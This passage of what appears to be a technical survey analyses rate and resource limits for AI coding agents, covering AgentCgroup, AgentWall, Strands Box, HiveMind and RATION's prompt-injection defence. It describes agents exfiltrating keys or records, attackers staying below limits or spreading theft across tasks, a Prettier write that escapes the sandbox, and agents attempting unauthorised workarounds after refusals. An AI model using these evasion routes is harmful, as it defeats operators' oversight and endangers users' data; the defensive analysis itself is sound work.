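However, a memory limit doesn't have to reserve memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the limits of several groups can add up to more than the machine has. An operator could limit each of 100 agents to 4,060 MB and count on their peaks not coinciding. After the agents' baseline use of 185 MB each, the machine would have room for 29 agents to peak at once. Zheng and colleagues report that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time, so on average about two agents would be at their peak. The waste in the table is therefore avoidable if the peaks are independent. They may not be if 100 agents start the same task simultaneously, and if memory runs out, the kernel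 has to kill a process.

Killing the harness, and not just the test suite, wastes a lot of time. Setting up the container and starting the agent took between 31% and 48% of a task's total time, mainly because the container images are several gigabytes. Zheng and colleagues also write that the model's context can't be saved, which is probably too strong, since harnesses usually keep a transcript on disk. But a restarted agent may take a different route to the solution, and any half-finished test run is lost.

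A soft limit on the whole container avoids killing processes, but it slows the harness along with the tests. A single limit also can't suit both a Git command that needs 13.5 MB and a test suite that needs 518 MB.

### One control group per command

AgentCgroup gives each shell command its own limits, inside the limits for the agent as a whole. It replaces the shell with a wrapper, so the harness needs no changes. A command then runs as follows:

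1. The harness starts a command through `bash -c`, and the wrapper creates a new control group below the agent's group.
2. If the agent has attached a hint, such as `AGENT_RESOURCE_HINT="memory:high"` for a test suite, the wrapper sets the soft limit to match.
3. The wrapper moves the command into the new group, where its child processes will also run.
4. If the command exceeds its limit, an eBPF program in the kernel can set a delay in milliseconds, and the command has to wait before it gets more memory. If that isn't enough, AgentCgroup freezes the group.
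5. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and running time and removes the group.

If the kernel still has to kill the command, or delays it so long that the command can't recover, the wrapper adds an explanation to the command's error output. In an invented example, it might tell the model that the tests needed 2.1 GB and that it should run fewer at once. Explanations helped in the ActPlane test, so they may help here too.

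AgentCgroup allocates processor time using sched_ext, a Linux feature that lets an eBPF program decide which process runs next. The program can give priority to commands that need a quick response.

Zheng and colleagues put the delays in the kernel because existing tools such as systemd-oomd react from outside it, which takes tens of milliseconds. That speed matters because memory use grew by up to about 3 GB a second, so a 50-millisecond reaction could let in another 150 MB, which may be too much on a machine that is nearly out of memory. Zheng and colleagues instead claim that a burst may be over before such tools react, but they found that bursts last one to two seconds.

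The design's per-command groups cover only shell commands, not built-in file tools or MCP servers. With Haiku, 98.5% of memory bursts above 300 MB happened during tool calls, compared with 67.3% with GLM. Limits on individual commands would do little about the remaining third of GLM's bursts.

AgentCgroup's delays are a dynamic rate limit, but unlike pH's delays, they depend on how scarce memory is and which agent has priority, so an agent can be slowed because of what another agent on the same machine is doing.

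### The replay test

To test the delays, Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three runs at 50 times the original speed. One was a high-priority run that peaked at 421 MB. The other two were copies of a low-priority run that peaked at 406 MB. The three runs together needed up to 1,233 MB.

| Memory available | Measure | No control | AgentCgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB | Processes that finished | 2 of 3 (66%) | 3 of 3 |
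| 1,300 MB | 95th-percentile wait for memory, high-priority run | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes when there was too little memory for all three. With AgentCgroup, the low-priority processes were delayed 239 times, but all three processes finished. The high-priority process took 2.8% longer. In the second test, its 95th-percentile wait for memory requests fell by 29%.

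The difference between 66% and 100% is a single process. More importantly, the baseline had no control at all. An ordinary soft limit on the low-priority runs, or a `memory.low` setting that protects the high-priority run's memory, might also have prevented the kill. The test therefore shows that delaying processes can replace killing them, but not that the delays have to come from eBPF.

The replay did not use a model, so the test also did not show whether agents give accurate hints or change their plans after reading the feedback. A live agent might respond to a delay by starting the command again, which would make the shortage worse. The test ran on a modified kernel because standard Linux lacks the hooks for AgentCgroup's memory delays.

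### The state of the kernel patches

In November 2025, *memcg* (Zhu, 2025) first proposed letting eBPF programs control how groups of processes receive memory. The seventh version, Zhu's *mm* of 26 May 2026, was still marked as a request for comments. It lets an eBPF program delay a process each time the kernel charges memory to its group, even below the soft limit. As of October 2026, this appears to be the latest version, and the official kernel does not appear to include the proposal.

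Zhu tested a dynamic limit in a case where a high-priority program held 3 GB of memory and then slept while a low-priority program tried to work. With a constant `memory.low` setting, the kernel kept protecting the sleeping program's memory, and the low-priority program completed 14,757 operations a second. An eBPF program that protected the memory only while the high-priority program was actively using it raised this to 551,083, or 37 times as many. When both programs were busy, the two methods performed about the same.

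A program outside the kernel could also change `memory.low` when the high-priority program goes to sleep. Hocko (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, asked why that wouldn't be enough. Zhu answered that software managing a whole cluster often owns these settings, so a second program changing them would interfere, and that short bursts need faster corrections. Those reasons make sense for a large cloud provider but matter less to a developer with three agents on one machine, where nothing else is likely to be adjusting the limits.

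The objections go beyond this one proposal. Corbet (2026), in *Controlling memory management with BPF*, reports that Roman Gushchin told a developers' meeting that none of the many proposals to manage memory with eBPF had reached the official kernel. Gushchin considered stability the biggest obstacle, because developers may have to support a hook indefinitely once programs depend on it. Another obstacle is safety, since a faulty eBPF program could leave the system unable to reclaim memory.

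Much of AgentCgroup's design doesn't need the patches. Standard Linux already has control groups, soft limits and freezing, so a wrapper could create a group for each command and a separate program could tighten that group's limits.

### Why retries and bursts are poor alarms

Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup to share machines fairly and did not test any attacks. But their measurements show how often a simple alarm would go off during ordinary coding work.

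Repetition can be a sign that an agent is stuck in a loop, but an alarm based on repeated test commands would have gone off in 136 of the 144 runs in AgentCgroup. The paper counted a retry group whenever an agent ran the same test command in three or more consecutive shell calls. These groups occurred in 28 of 33 runs with Haiku (85%) and 108 of 111 with GLM (97%). In one GLM run, the agent repeated its tests 56 times in a row.

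Many of these repetitions are probably normal development. If an agent edits a file with its built-in tool between two test runs, it makes no shell call, so the runs still count as consecutive. A more useful alarm might go off when a command keeps failing with the same error and no file has changed.

Memory bursts are no better as an alarm signal, because memory changed by more than 100 MB in 1.7% to 3.8% of the one-second intervals. An alarm at that threshold would go off between 8 and 18 times in a run of median length, which is about eight minutes. A much higher threshold could still catch the crudest resource exhaustion attacks, such as the endless loops in ACE.

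The duration of a burst may be more informative than its peak. Processor use exceeded half a core in 8.2% of the samples with Haiku and 0.5% with GLM. A program secretly mining cryptocurrency at full speed would exceed half a core in nearly every sample. A long compilation would too, but AgentCgroup records each command separately, so an operator could at least tell whether the load came from a compiler or from a command that was supposed to list files. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this kind of detection.

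Stealing a private key takes hardly any memory, so monitoring resource use would not reveal the theft, and delaying memory requests would barely slow it.

Control groups are more promising as a way to respond to an alarm from another monitor. If the monitor flags a command, it can freeze that command's group while a person or a second model compares the command with the user's request. pH's first delays were too short for this, but a freeze can last as long as necessary. A false alarm then delays the agent's work instead of destroying it.

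Freezing may take some time to complete, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so it can still come too late. A long freeze can also cause timeouts, as pH's delays could. A crontab job would not be frozen, because it starts in the cron scheduler's control group, not the agent's.

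## Limits on how often an agent may act: AgentWall, Strands Box and adaptive schemes

AgentCgroup limits the memory and processor time a command uses, but many harmful actions need little of either. An agent could send 500 unwanted emails without coming near a memory limit, whereas a limit on how often it may send email would stop it after the first few. Most such limits run above the kernel, in a proxy that receives and counts the agent's tool calls or network requests.

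### Windows and buckets

The simplest limiter counts actions per clock minute and starts again from zero when the next minute begins. With a cap of 30, an agent could take 30 actions in the last second of one minute and another 30 in the first second of the next. A sliding window avoids this by always looking back from the present. If *N*(*t*) is the number of actions allowed in the *W* seconds before time *t*, the limiter allows another one only if

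*N*(*t*) < *L*

so no period of *W* seconds can contain more than *L* actions.

A token bucket limits bursts and the long-run rate separately. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses the action or makes it wait. At the start of any period of *t* seconds, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and it gains at most *rt* more during the period. The agent can therefore take at most

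*b* + *rt*

actions in that time. This suits a coding agent that reads 20 files in quick succession and then waits for its model.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a proxy between the harness and its tools that can allow a call, refuse it or ask the user. In a test of its rate limit, a script sent 35 requests to run a command within 60 seconds, against a limit of 30. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five. The test confirms only that the counting works, because a clock-minute counter and a sliding window could both produce this result. It also didn't involve an agent, so it doesn't show how one would react to the refusals.

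AgentWall took 0.2 milliseconds on average to decide on a call. It made the expected decision in 13 of the 14 tests. The exception was `rm -rf /tmp/test`, which AgentWall should have referred to the user. It refused the command because its rule against `rm -rf /` matched any command beginning with that text.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway through which an application can offer its tools to agents. Its reference version allows 240 requests in 60 seconds for each combination of access key and IP address. The paper calls this a fixed window, but its formula describes a sliding one. One purpose of the limit is to reduce the damage a thief can do with a leaked key. However, a thief with ten IP addresses could make 2,400 requests a minute unless the operator adds the optional cap for the whole application.

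The gateway checks the limit before it runs any tool, so a refused request has no side effects. It responds to a refused request with HTTP status 429 (too many requests) and should include a waiting time. If it doesn't, the agent's software has to wait longer after each refusal.

### Strands Box: one history for all tools

AgentWall caps each tool separately, so an agent that has used up its allowance for a Slack tool might still post to Slack with a shell command. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox in developer preview for Macs, closes this gap by keeping one history of all the agent's actions that pass through the sandbox's checkpoints.

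According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the sandbox uses Seatbelt to confine the agent. Shell commands, Python code, calls to MCP servers and network requests each go to a separate checkpoint. Each checkpoint uses a rule engine to decide whether to allow the action, and all four write to the same history. In AWS's example, an agent that responds to outages may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. After posts at 12:00, 12:04 and 12:07, a fourth at 12:08 fails, and the error names the rule so that the agent can wait.

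The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that can count actions, count distinct values or add up amounts over a period. Another of AWS's examples, a cap of $100 a day on a payment service, requires adding up the amounts rather than counting the payments.

Adding up amounts is easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all $6,000 out, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Adding up requests instead is safer, since the rule then refuses the third transfer. But it presumably also counts transfers that later fail, so a few failed payments could use up a well-behaved agent's allowance.

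The history also has gaps. If the operator gives the agent direct access to a directory, the operating system enforces the boundary, but the rule engine receives no record of reads and writes inside it, so a rule limiting how many customer files the agent reads there would never take effect. InfoQ adds that the rules depend on trustworthy timestamps and a durable log, that longer logs can slow decisions, and that AWS's tools for proving properties of simpler policies don't work on rules that use history.

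The Slack cap of three posts and the payment cap of $100 are fixed rate limits, because they stay the same whatever else the agent does. Strands Box can also enforce rules that depend on what has already happened, such as allowing `git push` only after the tests pass. An operator could probably combine the two into a dynamic limit, such as three posts normally but only one after the agent has read customer data.

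### How much harm fits under the limit

A fixed limit lets an operator calculate the worst case without predicting what the agent will do. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, makes this argument using refunds as an example. If a rule outside the agent allows only one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the operator can work out the largest possible loss regardless of the latest prompt injection.

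The same reasoning works for rates. Suppose misuse begins at time 0, somebody stops the agent at time *T*, and no single action can do more than *h* units of harm. Under a token bucket,

harm ≤ *h* × (*b* + *rT*)

With a burst size of 30 and a refill rate of 0.5 per second, the agent can take at most 30 + 0.5 × 600 = 330 actions before a response that comes after ten minutes. If the shop has 50,000 customer records and each action copies one, it loses at most 330 of them. An agent without a limit that copied 100 records a second would have all of them in under nine minutes.

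The bound depends heavily on how fast somebody responds:

| Time until the agent stops | Most actions possible |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 330 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 10,050 |
| 60 hours, such as a weekend | 108,030 |

The third row is the time OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping the runs in July. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the burst size if an automatic system stops the agent within seconds, but the refill rate matters far more if the operator only checks on Monday morning. The bound applies to a single bucket, so a group of agents needs to share one for the bound to cover the whole group.

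The formula becomes less useful as *h* grows. If one request can return a page of 100 records, 330 requests can copy 33,000. If one command can delete the whole database, *h* is the whole database, and reducing the limit from 330 actions to 10 doesn't reduce the possible damage. Where a gateway can measure harm in dollars or records, the operator should limit that quantity directly. The operator should also block destructive commands that the task doesn't need, because even one is unsafe.

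### Counting tool calls or kernel events

An agent can also do a great deal with one tool call by writing a script and running it. The counts then differ enormously between the harness and the kernel (illustrative figures):

| Activity | Tool calls | Kernel events |
|---|---|---|
| A script uploads 5,000 files | 2, to write and run it | At least 5,000 file opens, plus the sends |
| `make` builds a large project | 1 | Thousands of new processes |
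| The agent makes a payment through a remote MCP server | 1 | A few sends over an encrypted connection |

AgentWall's limit of 30 calls would let the script run without delay. Sysdig reports that even ordinary work involves about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. A limit on kernel events applies to the script's work no matter how the agent started the script.

But kernel limits have to be much higher, because builds and tests also cause thousands of events. A cap on opened files would have to be 7,652 to spare 99% of ACE's benign sessions, and that would normally let the script upload all 5,000 files.

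More selective counts work better. An operator could count only files opened under a customer-data directory, or only connections to new addresses, as the virus throttle does. Kernel events don't help with the payment, because the kernel can't distinguish an encrypted request to pay $2 from one to pay $2,000. A network gateway such as the one in Strands Box can count the requests a script makes, even though the script is a single tool call.

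### HiveMind: a limit that follows the load

Fixed limits are too tight for some sessions and too loose for others, so adjusting them while the agent works seems natural. Internet connections have done this for decades, speeding up gradually while the network has capacity and slowing down sharply when it is congested. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) apply this method to coding agents that share access to one model provider. They took up the problem after running 11 agents at once and seeing three fail from connection errors.

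HiveMind is a proxy that limits how many requests to the model may be in progress at the same time. By default, it adjusts this limit *c* as follows:

- If the average response time is at or below a target, *c* rises by 0.5, up to a maximum.
- If the average is above the target, or the provider returns an error, HiveMind halves *c*, down to a minimum.

With a target of two seconds, the limit might change like this (an invented example):

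| Event | New limit |
|---|---|
| Start | 8 |
| Average response time of 1.6 seconds | 8.5 |
| Average response time of 2.7 seconds | 4.25 |
| Error from the provider | 2.125 |
| Average response time of 1.8 seconds | 2.625 |

After two bad readings, HiveMind would need 12 good ones to get from 2.125 back to 8. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then tries one.

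In simulations with at least ten agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind, and at most 18% failed with it. The adaptive limit may have contributed little to this reduction. In a test with 11 agents, none failed with the complete system, one failed without the adaptive limit, and seven failed without automatic retries. In another result for the same scenario, two of the 11 agents (18%) failed with the complete system, so a difference of one agent could easily be chance. Nearly all the tests used a simulated provider.

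HiveMind manages load and isn't meant to detect misuse. Stealing a key doesn't slow the provider's responses, so it wouldn't cause HiveMind to lower the thief's limit. Twenty honest agents starting at once would get a lower limit because they cause congestion.

To respond to misuse, a similar scheme would have to use warnings from a monitor instead of response times. pH did something similar when it doubled a process's delay with each further anomaly. If a monitor recognises misuse after *D* seconds and cuts the refill rate from *r* to *r*′, the most actions possible before the agent stops at time *T* are

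*b* + *rD* + *r*′(*T* − *D*)

Suppose the monitor takes one minute to detect misuse and then reduces the rate from 30 actions a minute to 3. With the earlier burst size and a ten-minute response time, the agent can take at most 30 + 30 + 27 = 87 actions instead of 330. The dynamic limit doesn't help if the monitor misses the misuse or if the harm is complete within the first minute.

### RATION: thresholds from past runs

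Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, base their limits on what similar tasks have needed before. Their system, from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, controls a task as follows:

1. A language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request. From "Email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", it would take the permitted recipient and the maximum number of messages.
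2. The model also assigns the task to a category, such as report delivery. Earlier harmless runs in that category determine which tools the agent may use.
3. The same runs supply three thresholds: for all tool calls, for calls that change something or contact an outside party, and for tokens, the units of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the harmless runs.
4. During the task, an ordinary program checks every tool call. It refuses calls that break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool.
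5. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

RATION counts over the whole task rather than per minute, so an agent can't avoid a threshold by working slowly. The thresholds are dynamic in an unusual direction, because they loosen when the agent exceeds them, while pH's limits tighten. After *k* interventions, a threshold that started at *θ* is

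*θ* × 1.5^*k*

An agent with an initial threshold of 10 calls could still make 1,000 if it persisted through 12 interventions, so these thresholds don't cap the harm. They work only if the agent drops the planted instruction when the program prompts it to reconsider, which a script already running on the machine would never do.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of tasks with prompt injections. Each cell gives the figure without a defence, followed by the figure with RATION:

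| Collection | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed, under attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION interfered much less with legitimate work than stricter defences did. A defence that gave the agent fewer tools reduced the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

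Most of the protection came from the fixed parts of RATION, as the researchers found on AgentDyn by adding one control at a time:

| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals as well | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of permitted tools as well | 5.9% | 63.6% |
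| Adjustable thresholds as well | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The thresholds stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The margin of error for task completion is about four points, so part of that drop may be chance. On the telecommunications tasks in DTap, the attack success rate was 6.4% with or without the thresholds. Attackers who could adapt their prompts to RATION raised it to 15.7%, mostly by changing tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run lowered it to 1.2%.

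In another test, when a web service refused requests with status 429, an agent without a defence sometimes tried unsafe workarounds, such as searching more widely than the user had authorised. This happened in 11.1% of runs, probably 2 of 18, and in none with RATION. A rate limiter can therefore provoke new misbehaviour by refusing an honest agent's request, which is a good reason to include an explanation and a waiting time with each refusal.

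### Four sessions under three policies

The next table compares three policies on four sessions. The static policy is the default sandbox in Codex, which allows broad reading but no network access. The fixed limit is the token bucket described above, which allows a burst of 30 tool calls and 30 more a minute. The dynamic limit uses the same bucket but falls to 3 calls a minute after an alarm. Both limits apply without a sandbox, and all the figures are invented.

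| Session | Static policy | Fixed limit | Dynamic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads one API key and sends it out | The send fails | The theft succeeds | The theft succeeds unless the alarm comes before the send |
| The agent copies 50,000 records to an outside server, one per call | Every send fails | At most 330 records leave in ten minutes | At most 87 leave if the alarm comes after one minute |
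| The agent keeps repeating a failing command | No effect | The loop continues at 30 calls a minute | The loop slows to 3 calls a minute if the monitor recognises it |
| A legitimate build starts 5,000 processes with one tool call | The build runs unless it needs a download | No effect | No effect unless the build sets off a false alarm |

The static policy does best against both thefts because neither session needs the network. If the agent's work required sending records to that server, the operator would have to allow the connection, and the sandbox would then let all 50,000 through. A rate limit adds the most in this case. It can't detect whether a transfer is legitimate, but it slows the transfer down, which gives somebody time to check.

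Limits also suit an agent stuck in a loop, because each repeated action is permissible on its own. Slowing the agent, however, only makes it waste resources more slowly. The agent needs a signal that it is stuck, so a threshold that prompts it to reconsider, as RATION's does, would probably help more than a delay.

The build runs smoothly because the limits count tool calls rather than new processes. Under a fixed limit of 60 new processes a minute, it would take over 80 minutes if the limiter delayed the excess processes, or fail if the limiter refused them.

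A single harmful write can get past all three policies. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that adds malicious code to the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter. The sandbox allows the write because the file is inside the workspace, and one write doesn't reach any limit. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox.

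The comparison in the table is based on reasoning, not measurement. No published experiment appears to have run the same agents and attacks under both a static policy and dynamic limits. RATION's test of one control at a time comes closest, but it only adds adjustable thresholds to existing rules, so it doesn't show how those thresholds would perform alone or whether constant ones would have worked as well. It also counts tool calls, so it provides little evidence about limits in the kernel.

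### False alarms, patience and tuning

RATION's thresholds produce false alarms by design. If 5% of harmless tasks exceed each of three thresholds, between 5% and 15% exceed at least one, depending on how much the three groups overlap. For a team that runs 200 harmless tasks a day, 10 to 30 would be interrupted. This is tolerable when an interruption is one extra question to the agent. If each alarm instead limited the agent to 3 calls a minute, a task with 100 calls left would take another 33 minutes. Simple warning signs such as repeated test commands would add false alarms, since these commands occurred in nearly all of AgentCgroup's ordinary coding runs.

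A patient attacker can stay below the limit. An agent that copied one record a minute would never empty the token bucket, yet it would take 1,440 records a day and all 50,000 in five weeks. A second limit over a longer window, such as 500 records a day, would stretch the same theft to at least 100 days and leave more time for somebody to notice. RATION's totals cover a single task, so an attacker who could spread the theft over many tasks would start each one with a fresh allowance.

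Choosing thresholds may be easier than it sounds in some settings. Du and colleagues also tried the 80th percentile and the maximum of the harmless runs, and the attack success rate on AgentDyn stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%. This may be because the other controls had already stopped most attacks. The harmless runs also came from the same collections of tasks as the test, whereas a real team's work changes from month to month.

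An operator without such a history can start from the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the shop can tolerate losing 100 records, each call copies one record, the burst size is 30 calls and the operator takes ten minutes to respond. The refill rate can then be at most (100 − 30)/10 = 7 calls a minute. If legitimate work needs 20 calls a minute, no refill rate meets both requirements. The operator then has to respond within three and a half minutes, respond somewhat later than that but with a smaller burst size, or make each call less harmful, for example by hiding most of the fields in a record.
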